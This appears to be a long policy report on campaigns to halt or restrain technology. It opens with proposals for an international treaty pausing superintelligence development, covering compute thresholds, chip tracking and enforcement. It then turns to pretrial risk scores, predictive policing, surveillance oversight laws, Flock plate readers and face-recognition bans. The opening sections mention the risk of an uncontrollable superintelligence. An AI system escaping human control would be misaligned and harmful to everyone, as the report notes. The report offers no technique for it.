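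Some people answer that the United States should build superintelligence before China and use its lead to build it carefully. Scher points out that this lead might give researchers only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. MIRI argues that China has its own reason to sign an agreement, since an uncontrollable superintelligence would threaten every country, including the one that built it. This would persuade Chinese leaders only if they believe in the danger. MIRI suggests starting with easier steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by advance notice of large training runs and then verifiable limits.

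Bengio told company researchers about a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control, and the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Several agreements that MIRI uses as models came later, including the 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. These agreements show that rivals can accept inspections and limits, but an AI treaty that took as long to reach would come too late if superintelligence is only a few years away.

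MIRI answers doubts about political will by arguing that many policies look impossible until a crisis changes the politics. This is true of some policies, but it gives no reason to expect the right crisis in time. Stop AI has a much weaker plan. It would stop American companies first and then help people in China and Russia peacefully resist their governments, because it has "faith that they will want what we want".

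### Whether anyone could enforce a halt

MIRI's plan relies on computer chips being hard to hide. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Under the draft treaty, an international body would track chips from the factory. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored site. Training runs above 10²² calculations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

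An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ training calculations per second, so 16 of them running at full speed would take about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. Anyone trying to cheat would therefore need a larger cluster, which is harder to buy and hide, or a more efficient way to train.

More efficient training is the bigger problem. Elmore shares Karnofsky's worry that better methods could cause a sudden leap when a pause ends, and she mentions raising the limit slowly on a schedule as one remedy. MIRI would instead restrict research into better training methods and faster chips, and cites as one precedent the American law that made some nuclear research secret from the moment it was created. PauseAI also considers limits on publishing such research, because it expects that training a superintelligence could eventually cost a few thousand dollars.

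Governments would find research on training methods much harder to police than chips, because a researcher can work out a better method without any equipment an inspector would notice. Under the draft treaty, surprise inspections would also need unanimous approval from a council, at first just the United States and China. Unless the detailed rules prevent it, a country might block an inspection of its own laboratories. If other measures failed, the treaty would allow cyberattacks or military strikes on sites developing superintelligence, and a strike on a nuclear power could start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to prevent.

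Critics of the draft also say that it would slow practical safety research that depends on more advanced models, and that it lacks a good plan for ending the halt. MIRI hopes that the extra time would let researchers learn how to design superhuman AI safely. Even an imperfect halt might give them years by making illegal training slow, expensive and risky, but only if cheaters did not catch up with them first.

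### How far this is like abolition

Most opponents of AI companies are closer to reformers than to abolitionists, in the sense prison campaigners use those words. Mariame Kaba's test looks at long-term goals, and PauseAI, MIRI and the signatories of the 2025 statement all describe conditions under which development could resume. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause an "instrument" and would support something else if it worked better. Stop AI comes closest to abolition, because it wants to destroy the models, disband the companies and never resume development.

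Campaigners who all call for a "pause" could want halts that differ by decades, depending on the conditions for ending them. Sanders and Casar's pause on other advanced AI could end as soon as a new agency had published its rules and set up its reviews. A halt that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe might never end, because scientists may never reach that consensus. PauseAI accepts that the safety problem may be unsolvable, in which case its pause would be permanent.

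Police abolitionists would have another reason to hesitate over a treaty, because they want governments to have less power to watch people. MIRI's treaty would require governments to track computer chips, supervise research and use their intelligence agencies to look for violations.

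## Whether to repair or reject crime-prediction software

Nobody has yet tried MIRI's treaty, but campaigners against racism in the American justice system have already had to choose whether to repair or reject software that courts and police were using. The choice divided people who had worked together. Courts use scores that estimate how defendants will behave if released before trial, and police have used software to choose places and people to watch.

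### What a pretrial risk score does

American judges can demand money bail, a sum that defendants lose if they fail to return to court. In California, most people who post bail go through a bail bond company, which typically charges 10% of the bail amount and keeps the fee even if prosecutors never file charges, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). Those who can't raise the money often stay in jail until their case ends, though no court has convicted them.

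Reformers wanted judges to rely on a forecast instead of cash bail. Court or probation staff enter facts such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. A formula built from the records of past defendants turns these facts into a score for the chance that the defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again before trial. The most common tool in California, the Public Safety Assessment, uses only information available when someone enters jail, so staff don't have to interview anyone. The judge sees the score but still makes the decision. *Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) cites a study of Kentucky in which judges did not always use the scores and differed in how they used them.

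In May 2017 five organisations of public defenders and other defence lawyers endorsed the scores in the National Association for Public Defense's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. They wrote that judges set higher bail for Black defendants than for white ones, and that New Jersey was releasing defendants in 90% of cases after introducing a score statewide. Washington, D.C., also released 90%, without using financial bonds. But Washington does not jail anyone for being unable to pay, and that rule alone might explain its release rate.

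The defenders also cited evidence from Kentucky that Black and white defendants with the same score missed court and faced new arrests at almost the same rates. ProPublica found that another tool's mistakes fell more heavily on Black defendants, and both findings can be true of a single tool. Suppose a court scores 1,000 people from each of two groups. In both groups, 40% of people with a high score and 10% of people with a low score are later arrested again.

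| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 500 | 200 |
| New arrests among them | 200 (40%) | 80 (40%) |
| Low scores | 500 | 800 |
| New arrests among them | 50 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| People with no new arrest | 750 | 840 |
| High scores among them | 300 (40%) | 120 (14%) |

A high score means the same thing in both groups, but among people who are not arrested again, members of group A are nearly three times as likely to have received one. Designers can shrink that gap. But when two groups have different arrest rates, no imperfect forecast can mean the same thing for both groups and also give wrongly high and wrongly low scores at the same rates in each.

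Arrest rates also depend on where police go. If officers patrol group A's streets more heavily, its members will be arrested more often for the same conduct, and a formula built from those arrests will predict more arrests for the group. Movva argues that technical definitions of fairness miss this because they treat arrest records as facts about defendants, when the records also reflect where police patrol. Engineers can repair the formula, but they seldom have better crime data to build it from.

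### Civil rights groups against the scores

In July 2018 more than 100 civil rights and community organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), signed a statement opposing the scores as a substitute for money bail. They wanted courts to end money bail without adopting scores, make fewer exceptions to release and hold proper hearings. In *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, a press release from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, David Robinson of the policy group Upturn said that people should ask "risk of what?" He said the tools use data about things like failed drug tests and missed court dates, but tempt judges to think they can tell who will hurt someone or flee.

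The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund, a charity that had paid bail for more than 3,000 New Yorkers, offered the most concrete evidence. New York City's tool had rated 88% of the fund's clients a moderate to high risk of flight and had not recommended their release, yet 95% of clients made all their court dates. The fund's clients may not have been typical defendants, and a "moderate" risk can still mean that most people return. But a judge who followed the tool would have jailed many people who would have come back to court.

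Besides rejecting the scores, the signers set out how places that kept them should limit the harm. Later that year, Upturn and six other organisations asked California's courts to rewrite their draft rules for using the scores (Upturn's *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018)). The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which had supported the development of the tools, replied to the signers that it shared many of their goals but still thought the scores valuable.

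Some supporters became less sure. In 2017 the defence lawyers wrote that worries about racial bias "should not be used to deter" courts from using scores. They left that out when they revised the passage in *Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019). Twenty-seven researchers also raised a technical objection. *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, by Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle, summarises their argument that many tools define flight and danger too broadly, and that none could adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's.

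The biggest defection came in February 2020, when the Pretrial Justice Institute, a Baltimore non-profit, wrote in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) that the tools could "no longer be a part of our solution". The institute had helped to spread the scores to most American states, as Simonite (2020) reported in *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't*. It admitted that it had heard the objections about three years earlier and had been too focused on fighting money bail to listen. Some places that adopted its plan had released many more people, but many had not, and racial disparities persisted in both groups.

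Researchers replied in an open letter, which they expanded into *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. They defended the tools' accuracy and stressed that scores could help only where judges used them. The Institute had also thought the tools' influence was limited, and that places succeeded because officials were committed to jailing fewer people. If that is right, giving up the scores will not reduce jail populations either unless officials want to jail fewer people.

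### Proposition 25

California's legislature passed a law in 2018 to end money bail. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported that most people arrested for misdemeanours would go free automatically, while people accused of violent crimes would stay in jail. Those accused of less serious felonies could make their case to a judge. The law also made risk scores mandatory, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). Bail companies, facing ruin, gathered enough signatures to suspend the law and force a referendum on it, Proposition 25, in November 2020.

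The governor, the state Democratic Party and several trade unions wanted voters to keep the law. So did the Advancement Project, a civil rights organisation, because so many people were in jail only for lack of money. The ACLU of Southern California opposed the law, as did the bail industry and most law enforcement groups.

Human Rights Watch explained in *Californians Vote for Criminal Legal System Reform* (2020) why it had also campaigned for a no vote. It objected to the scores, but it also had concerns that an unbiased score would not have resolved. It thought the law gave judges almost unlimited discretion to jail people before trial with no chance of release, and expanded probation departments to supervise people whom no court had convicted.

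Voters rejected the law by 56.4% to 43.6%, according to the California Secretary of State. Human Rights Watch took the result as a sign of the reform movement's growing power and noted that the same voters had refused to toughen parole and theft laws. But the law got 56.3% of the vote in liberal San Francisco and only 18.8% in conservative Lassen County, so many people who voted no probably wanted to keep money bail. The civil rights groups' campaign may not have changed the outcome.

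### What California got instead

The vote kept money bail but did not stop courts from using risk scores. In 2019 the state had already set aside $75 million for pilot programmes in 17 courts. California Legislature's *SB 36* (2019) required agencies to validate their tools and the courts' governing council to publish data on possible bias. The state then paid to extend the programme statewide. By mid-2025 all 58 of California's trial courts used a risk score, and local agencies had produced 191,381 risk reports in a year.

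The Judicial Council's figures for that year, which leave out Los Angeles, show how people got out of jail while their cases continued.

| How people got out | Within two days | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed a promise at the jail to appear | 128,231 | 3,841 | 132,072 |
| Paid bail | 70,038 | 12,351 | 82,389 |
| Judge accepted a promise to appear | 20,408 | 23,848 | 44,256 |
| Judge ordered monitoring | 8,819 | 13,687 | 22,506 |

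More people got out by paying bail than were released by a judge who had read a risk report. Judges sent 50,938 cases to monitoring, almost 9,000 more than the year before, and most of the programme's money went to local agencies, typically probation departments. So California has money bail, risk scores and the growth in supervision that Human Rights Watch had warned about. The opponents did block the law's broad new powers to detain people, which is a gain for anyone a judge would have held under them.

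Official results from the pilots were good. Davis Vanguard, a local news site, reported that pretrial release rose 5.7% for misdemeanours, and California Courts Newsroom's *Pretrial Programs Released More Defendants Before Trial, Decreased Rearrest Rates* reported that rearrest rates fell. Most of the pilot courts had also started sending people reminders of their court dates, so the scores may account for only part of the improvement.

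In March 2021, California's Supreme Court ruled that judges must consider what a defendant can afford when setting bail, but it did not settle the argument about algorithms. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, later found no evidence that the ruling had reduced bail amounts or the number of people in jail before trial, according to The Marshall Project's *Did the California Supreme Court Just Remake the State's Bail System?* (2026).

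The court went further in April 2026, in the case of Gerald Kowalczyk, a homeless man who had used a credit card he found on the ground to buy a $7 cheeseburger. He had more than 60 convictions, and the risk tool put him in its highest category. A judge set bail at $75,000 and then denied it entirely, and Kowalczyk spent six months in jail. The Supreme Court ruled that judges cannot set bail that defendants prove they cannot pay. Prosecutors who want to hold someone must show that the case falls within narrow categories in the state constitution, mostly involving violence. Courts can still use the software, but a high score alone is no longer enough to keep a defendant in jail.

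### LASER and PredPol in Los Angeles

The LAPD's LASER programme named people to watch, unlike PredPol, which marked places. LASER, short for Los Angeles' Strategic Extraction and Restoration, began as an attempt to reduce shootings in the Newton Division, an area with more than 40 active gangs (Bureau of Justice Assistance). Analysts gave people points for their arrest records, gang affiliation, probation or parole status and recent contacts with police. Each of the department's 21 areas then listed its top 12 "chronic offenders", or about 250 people across the city, for officers to track and interview. A stop could therefore raise someone's score and give officers a reason to stop them again.

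Seventeen organisations, including the ACLU, condemned predictive policing products in August 2016 as biased and secretive (Common Dreams (2016)). In May 2018 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition published a report on the LAPD's programmes and asked the department's inspector general to review them. Police commissioners held a special meeting on the subject in July, and in August the department suspended its lists of offenders.

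In March 2019 the inspector general reported that 44% of the "chronic offenders" had one arrest for violent crime or none, according to Techdirt's *LAPD Watchdog Says Department's Data-Based Policing Is Producing Nothing But Wasted Time*. He also could not establish whether PredPol had reduced crime, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. He recommended repairing the programmes with tougher standards for collecting data, keeping records and telling the public about policies. The coalition wanted them abolished. The department ended LASER in 2019 and PredPol in April 2020. It blamed pandemic budget cuts for the end of PredPol, while the coalition credits its campaign. Both explanations may be partly right, since a department short of money can most easily cut a product that nobody can show to work.

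The department announced the replacement, "Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing", in the same month. PredPol's maker changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition argues in *The Ghosts of White Supremacy in AI Reform* that the replacement's "inputs, data processing systems, and policing outputs remain the same". Inverse's *LAPD's new data-driven policing is just as racist as its old ways* also concluded, from documents the coalition released in 2021, that the replacement largely shared the old programmes' flaws.

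The coalition's claim about the inputs is well supported, because the department still collects crime reports and arrest records and uses them to direct officers. But the coalition overstates its case about the outputs, because the department no longer gives officers a ranked list of 12 people in each area, and that change matters to the people who were listed.

### How algorithms come to be abandoned

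In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms in policing, welfare, hiring, education and other fields. They searched databases of AI incidents, consulted campaigners and built a timeline of each case from news reports, court documents and other public records. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, at least in some places. Sixteen of the campaigns took place outside the United States.

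The researchers identified six phases, which can overlap, repeat or fail to occur:

- **Discovery:** the public learns that an algorithm exists or that it does harm.
- **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence, for example by auditing its results or requesting public records.
- **Dissemination:** they spread their findings through the press, protests or social media.
- **Dialogue:** the owner answers, often by denying the harm.
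- **Decision:** the owner, a court or a legislature keeps, repairs or ends the algorithm.
- **Death:** the owner moves to something else, and people it harmed may seek redress.

The public can take a long time to learn that police are using a tool. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before the public knew. The researchers found that consumer products were dropped faster. People who use a chatbot can see when it goes wrong, but people whom an agency scores may not know that the score exists. Publicity also helped get tools withdrawn. Oregon dropped a tool for screening child welfare reports weeks after an Associated Press story about it.

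Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so voluntarily. Campaigners who went to court waited years. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose home care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours, plus more than $40,000 on experts, to win a settlement. Passing laws to ban a kind of algorithm took much less time. Many owners tried to repair their algorithm before abandoning it, so a demand for repair does not always prevent abandonment.

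The 24 successes do not show that such campaigns usually win. The researchers chose cases with plenty of public documents, which favours campaigns that attracted attention. They also counted PredPol as abandoned because some cities had dropped it, though dozens of others still had contracts. Their most useful finding for campaigners choosing a target is that owners abandon stand-alone products more easily than algorithms that other work depends on. California's risk scores now feed into judges' decisions, monitoring and a state budget, so a court that dropped them would have to replace part of that system.

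### When the tool goes and the decision stays

When software is removed, someone usually still makes the decision it informed. Police without PredPol have to send patrols somewhere, and judges without a score have to decide whom to release. Most owners in the abandonment study also left past decisions in place. Oregon, for example, did not reopen the child welfare cases that its tool had helped to close.

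The product can also survive. SoundThinking now owns PredPol's technology and still maintains versions of it. A city's ban on predictive policing, such as Oakland's, can keep a later police chief from buying the software again, but only in that city.

For bail, changes to the rules on who can go to jail have mattered more than the choice of tool. The Marshall Project reports that five years after New York limited the charges for which judges could set bail, judges were detaining far fewer people than they probably would have under the old law. Black defendants there still often face higher bail than white defendants on the same charges. Racial disparities also remain significant in New Jersey, which kept its algorithm.

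Illinois passed a law in 2021 to abolish money bail, and prosecutors there can now ask a judge to detain someone as a danger to the public or a flight risk. In 2026, police accused a man who was on electronic monitoring while awaiting trial of fatally shooting a Chicago police officer, and Republican legislators then called for changes to the law. Their proposals would have made it easier to revoke release, or had judges presume that people with violent convictions should stay in jail, but would not have brought back money bail.

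## Whether oversight laws restrain police surveillance

In 2016 the ACLU and other campaigners began asking cities to pass Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS) laws, which would prevent police from adopting surveillance tools in secret. The laws require police to describe a tool in public and win a city council vote before using it. More than 20 American cities and counties have passed one, according to *The Master's Tools and a Mission*, the published version of Southerland's study of these laws. Some supporters want police to use surveillance under proper rules, while others, including Southerland, hope that councils will learn to refuse it.

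### How a CCOPS law works

The ACLU wrote a model bill for cities to adapt. Under a law based on it, a police department that wants licence-plate readers first publishes an impact report on how the cameras work, how officers will use them and how they could affect people's civil rights. It also publishes a use policy, a binding set of rules on who may search the records, how long the department keeps them and which other agencies can see them. In some cities an advisory body then reviews both documents and makes a recommendation.

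The council then votes. Under the model bill, members should approve a tool only if its benefits outweigh its costs, the proposal protects civil rights, and the tool will not harm any one community more than others. If they approve it, the department must report every year on how it used the tool, what it cost, who received the data and what complaints people made. After a public hearing on that report, the council can tighten the rules or end the programme. Tools that police already own go through the same process, and if the council has not approved one within 180 days, police must stop using it.

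The model bill lets people sue over violations, makes those violations a crime and keeps illegally gathered evidence out of court. The four cities that Southerland studied kept the right to sue but dropped the criminal penalties and the evidence rule. They also left out the requirement that police stop using an unapproved tool, and they let police skip the approval process in an emergency.

### Southerland's four cities

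Southerland chose Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco because only they had a separate advisory body like the one in the model bill. He read news reports, meeting minutes and the documents that police published under the laws, and interviewed people who served on the advisory bodies. The table shows those bodies as he found them around the start of 2022.

| City | Law passed | Advisory body | Members |
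|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 2017 | Community Surveillance Working Group | 4 unpaid volunteers, 3 seats empty |
| Oakland | 2018 | Privacy Advisory Commission | 9 unpaid volunteers |
| Berkeley | 2018 | Police Accountability Board | 7 members, 2 seats empty |
| San Francisco | 2019 | Privacy and Surveillance Advisory Board | 8 members, only one from outside city government |

None of these bodies can overrule a council. Southerland warned that his evidence does not allow precise measurement, and that nobody may ever know whether police gave up a particular tool because of the law or for some other reason. He did not compare the four cities with similar ones that had no law. He also picked the places whose laws come closest to the model, so the average CCOPS law probably does less than his cases suggest.

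### What the laws uncovered and stopped

Seattle passed its stronger 2017 oversight law after a series of secret purchases. In 2012 residents learned that police had bought two drones and a wireless network that could track phones. The council passed a weaker law in 2013, and police ignored it when they bought software for monitoring people's social media posts. The 2017 law required every city department to list its surveillance tools. A member of the advisory group told Southerland she learned from this process that the transport department was constantly tracking the location of cars and people through the WiFi signals from their devices. The department used the data to manage traffic.

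Seattle's surveillance law played only a limited part in the city's best-known success, the Clearview case. Clearview AI sells face recognition software that searches photographs gathered from the internet. In 2020 a resident's request under ordinary public records law revealed that a Seattle detective had been using the software without approval, possibly since September 2019. The detective had ignored the surveillance law completely, but because that law existed, investigators had a clear rule to apply and the city reprimanded the detective. Campaigners used the scandal to win a ban on government use of face recognition from the King County council in 2021.

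Oakland's law grew out of a campaign against a $10.9 million surveillance centre that would have linked more than 700 cameras across the city. Brian Hofer, who had no training in the subject, went to City Hall in 2013 to oppose the centre, and later chaired the new privacy commission and helped write the law. In 2020 the commission was reviewing a crime analysis program when members noticed that it could also predict crime. They proposed banning predictive policing and biometric surveillance, which identifies people from their bodies, and the council agreed in January 2021. A city without a review process would probably have bought the program without anyone outside the police noticing the feature.

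The commission also stopped a smaller project before it started. The Chamber of Commerce wanted to spend a $75,000 grant on cameras in Chinatown and share the pictures with police. Commissioners said they could not recommend it, the proposal was withdrawn, and the city spent the money on better street lighting.

Southerland also reports a resident's claim that Oakland police used cell-site simulators, which imitate phone masts to track phones, dozens of times in 2007 but only three times after the law passed. This fits the idea that police use surveillance less when they have to account for it, but they might have used the simulators less anyway as they found other ways to locate phones.

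### Where the laws failed

Oakland police defeated part of the city's oversight law by not doing the paperwork it required. The commission began reviewing the city's licence-plate readers in 2019. By early 2021 police had not audited the system, recorded other agencies' requests for data or given the council its annual reports. The commission found that officers made most searches within 48 hours of a scan, although the department kept the data for two years. Members found only one case in which the cameras had been instrumental in solving a crime. They recommended a two-year halt, but police kept using the cameras. In September 2021 Hofer sued the city, accusing police of withholding reports, sharing data with federal agencies against their own policy and flying a drone twice without telling the commission.

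Seattle's police did write their reports, but the council usually sided with them. The working group asked the city to keep licence-plate data for 45 days instead of 90, but the council chose 90. By September 2021 it had approved eight police technologies and rejected none. Unpaid volunteers had to check the 353-page policy document for the police cameras. Michelle Merriweather, who runs the Urban League of Metropolitan Seattle and sat on the group, said that without the ACLU's expert the process would be little more than a "rubber stamp". An average of only nine people commented on each of 17 technologies, and a city review found that most were white and lived in neighbourhoods that police did not watch especially closely.

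Berkeley's reviewers approved all four tools they considered and left little public record of any objections. In San Francisco, officials reviewed other officials' plans. Police there listed 44 surveillance technologies, but more than two years after the law passed, only two had an approved policy. The law let officers keep using the rest in the meantime, so a slow review benefited the police. In March 2024, San Francisco voters weakened the law further by passing Proposition E, which lets police try a new tool for up to a year before submitting a policy for it.

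These failures have different remedies. A city can pay its volunteers or keep officials off the board, and Southerland recommends giving advisory bodies staff and the power to demand police records. A council that trusts the police is harder to fix, because it will approve most tools however good the advice is.

### The rubber stamp and the ratchet

Abolitionists had predicted much of this. Khan and White argued in 2021 that police would describe surveillance in the most flattering terms in their reports, and that councils would then approve it. Their example was New York, where the police published their first reports under the 2020 disclosure law and declared their tools harmless. Groups that had called the law "vital legislation" soon called it weak. Khan and White also objected to how the idea began, saying that in 2015 the ACLU's Los Angeles office drafted an early version with the LAPD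 without consulting the people the department was watching.

Southerland accepts much of this and adds an example. In 1968, after a public outcry that almost led to a complete ban on wiretapping, Congress allowed it under strict conditions, including a judge's warrant. Police have tapped far more phones since then, and Congress has kept adding to the crimes that justify a wiretap. We cannot tell how many taps there would have been without the law, but Congress did not use it to phase out wiretapping.

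Even so, he thinks that opponents of surveillance should use CCOPS laws as a ratchet, tightening limits on surveillance without letting them slip back. They can draw facts from every annual report and use every review to demand that the council drop a tool. Each ban makes the next one easier to imagine, because residents see that police can manage without the technology. He compares this strategy to that of lawyers who hated the Fugitive Slave Law of 1850 but worked within it to delay and obstruct the return of people who had escaped slavery. He would also change the laws so that councils start from a presumption against surveillance, and he would give public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, a formal role in the reviews. EFF defends the laws more simply, arguing that a community can use one to reject a tool outright.

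By early 2022 the record favoured the abolitionists. Councils had approved nearly every tool that reached a vote, and Southerland himself found "scant evidence" that the laws had been central to stopping surveillance, apart from the bans on particular technologies. But Oakland's bans suggest that review doesn't always end in approval. The later fights over Flock Safety's licence-plate readers are a better test, because police badly wanted the cameras and many residents came to fear them.

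### Flock cameras in Oakland

Flock sells the cameras and the database behind them. Police departments can share their records with one another, so an officer in one city can look up where a car has been in another. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police in other states had used the system to run immigration searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports people. Oakland police assured the privacy commission that this would not happen there, because state and city law forbid sharing the data with federal agencies (Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*). But such a law is hard to enforce if a local officer somewhere else can run the search and pass on the results.

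Oakland police began using Flock cameras in 2024. The following year they asked for a new contract that would let them add movable cameras and connect private ones. The commission voted 4–2 against the plan in October 2025, and a council committee split 2–2 in November, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Hofer, by then a former chair of the commission, sued the city again that week (Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025)). In December the full council approved the $2.25 million contract 7–1.

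So the council overruled its own advisers, as Khan and White would have expected, but it also added conditions. Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network* lists a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, quarterly independent audits and a requirement to invite bids from other companies within 18 months. An abolitionist could fairly say these conditions made it easier for nervous councillors to vote yes.

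The city still had not signed the contract by August 2026, according to an interview with a local writer who follows the council (Oakland Review of Books, *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?*, 2026). The existing cameras kept running, probably under an older agreement with the state highway patrol, but police could not add the new ones. Nobody has explained the delay. One theory is that the city is waiting to see what happens in court. If so, the threat of a lawsuit has held back the expansion more than the commission's vote did.

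Oakland police failed to produce the annual report in 2021 but now do so. It showed that the city's roughly 290 cameras scanned licence plates about 638 million times in 2025, or about 6,000 times per camera per day. When Southerland looked at Seattle, police cars there were scanning about 13.5 million plates a year. The two systems differ, since Oakland's cameras stand on poles and run all day, but one of the country's strongest oversight laws did not stop Oakland police from building a system that makes about 47 times as many scans as Seattle's did.

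The report did help opponents. Residents quoted the 638 million figure in comments to the City of Oakland in July 2026, when police wanted to widen the list of reasons for searching the database. The report also raised doubts about the police's earlier assurance to Oakland North that they had always kept agencies outside California out of their Flock data. The writer interviewed by the Oakland Review of Books says that the report shows dozens of agencies with access, some of them in other states.

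Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission is short of members. Its *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) listed two of its nine seats as vacant that September, and some members resigned during the Flock dispute. The minutes show that only five members voted when the commission reviewed the plate-reader report in June 2026 (Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026).

### San Diego turns its cameras off

San Diego comes closest to what Southerland hoped for. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors. Organisers fought the project for two years and built an unusual coalition of fiscal conservatives who disliked the cost, liberals who wanted a proper process, and more radical groups that needed a way to find out what police were buying. They stopped the streetlight programme and drafted the oversight law that became the city's Trust Ordinance.

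The victory did not last. The council approved Flock plate readers in 2023 and renewed its support several times, most recently in June 2026. By then the city also had 500 smart streetlight cameras again. The oversight law prevented none of this, and the mayor could point to its safeguards as a reason to trust the cameras.

Flock lost political support within a few weeks that autumn. The ACLU's local branch sued the city in September. In October Stephen Whitburn, a councillor who had repeatedly voted for Flock, withdrew his support because families feared that the cameras were helping ICE. The council's budget committee then voted to end the contract, although the mayor could still veto the decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*). On 12 November news broke that police had allegedly used the cameras to track one of their own officers and a domestic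 violence victim during an internal investigation. Raul Campillo, another supporter, changed sides the same day.

Under the Trust Ordinance, the council reviews each surveillance technology every year and can cancel it. The council president brought the review forward from December, and on 16 November members voted 7–0 to end the programme. The mayor, who had said a month earlier that limiting plate readers would make life easier for criminals, promised not to veto the decision. He said that San Diego had some of the strongest safeguards in the country, but that "safeguards alone are not enough" (PANA, *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), reprinting a report by the broadcaster KPBS). The council also turned off the 500 streetlight cameras (KOGO News, *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026)).

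Southerland's argument fits this case. The review gave opponents a ready-made vote when a scandal had made the cameras hard to defend. But the law did not create the scandal or the fear of ICE, and both were probably necessary to end the programme. Whether San Diego has a ratchet depends on what happens next, because the council ended the programme without banning the technology. Campillo had asked for a suspension until police could show they had better safeguards. Neither his objection nor Whitburn's would rule out plate readers under another president or a better-run department.

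### Councils that must say yes and councils that must say no

A city can drop Flock without an annual review. In September 2026 the council in Albany, a small city next to Berkeley, rejected a new contract for license-plate readers three days before the old one expired (Aleksey (2026), in *Flock is out*). Other decisions have been less final. Richmond, also near Oakland, shut its Flock cameras down in late 2025 over privacy breaches, but they had evidently come back on by September 2026, when its council put off a vote until staff could show that the cameras solved crimes. Police warned that the delay might leave them without working cameras by the end of the year (Umanzor (2026), in *City council wants proof that license-plate readers solve crimes*).

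Police also keep requesting surveillance technology. Berkeley's department sought more cameras and drones in late 2025, and the city shelved the plan after protests. By May 2026 the council's agenda included a two-year renewal of the city's license plate readers for up to $330,000 and new Flock software for investigators (City of Berkeley, 2026). The sharpest criticism came from the city's Peace and Justice Commission, which called Flock an "immigration data broker", rather than from the board that reviews surveillance under the CCOPS law.

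Most police customers nationwide have stayed with Flock. Eight cities paused or cancelled their contracts between summer and the start of November 2025, while the company signed about 800 contracts that year. Cancellations have spread since, especially around San Francisco Bay, and San Francisco's contract is up for renewal in February 2027 (KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026)).

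Los Angeles is the most awkward case for abolitionists who oppose CCOPS laws, because the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition is based there. In October 2026 the city council voted 9–6 against a trial of plate readers made by Axon, another police supplier. The trial still went ahead, because the city's police commission had already approved it and the council needed ten votes to send the agreement back (Rainey (2026), in *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*). Under a CCOPS law the police would have needed a majority in favour, so the same vote would have stopped the trial.

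## Whether bans on face recognition last

San Diego's council voted to end its plate-reader programme, and a later council can vote to restart it. A ban is harder to undo, because police cannot use the tool again until lawmakers change the law. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own use of face recognition, and about two dozen cities and counties followed. Most of those laws are still in force. But Virginia lifted its ban after a year, New Orleans repealed much of its own, and police in several cities got someone else to run the searches.

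### Counting the bans

EFF lists 17 cities and counties that stopped their own governments from using face recognition. *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (The Markup, 2021) adds Alameda in California and Easthampton in Massachusetts. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) adds Jackson in Mississippi, Teaneck in New Jersey and Worcester in Massachusetts. Austin and Anchorage bring the total to 24. The Security Industry Association, a trade body for companies that sell such equipment, counted 21 in 2024, plus the state of Vermont, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. Some entries are temporary halts, so the total depends on what counts as a ban.

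| Who must stop | Example | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| All city departments | San Francisco, 2019 | Covers 53 departments, including the police |
| City departments and businesses | Portland, Oregon, 2020 | Covers shops, restaurants and other places open to the public, unless another law requires face recognition |
| Police only | Virginia, 2021 | Covers local and campus police until the legislature authorises use |
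| Police, temporarily | Springfield, Massachusetts, 2020 | Moratorium until 2025 |
| Police body cameras, temporarily | California, 2019 | Expired in January 2023 |
| Almost everyone except the police | Baltimore, 2021 | Covered residents, businesses and most of city government until December 2022 |

No American city has banned face recognition completely. Portland came closest, and its ban on business use prompted Amazon to lobby the city for the first time. New York City may also ban business use. By August 2026, a bill to stop businesses from scanning customers' faces had the support of the mayor's administration and a majority of the council, according to *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026). Madison Square Garden's owner had used face recognition to keep out lawyers who were suing it.

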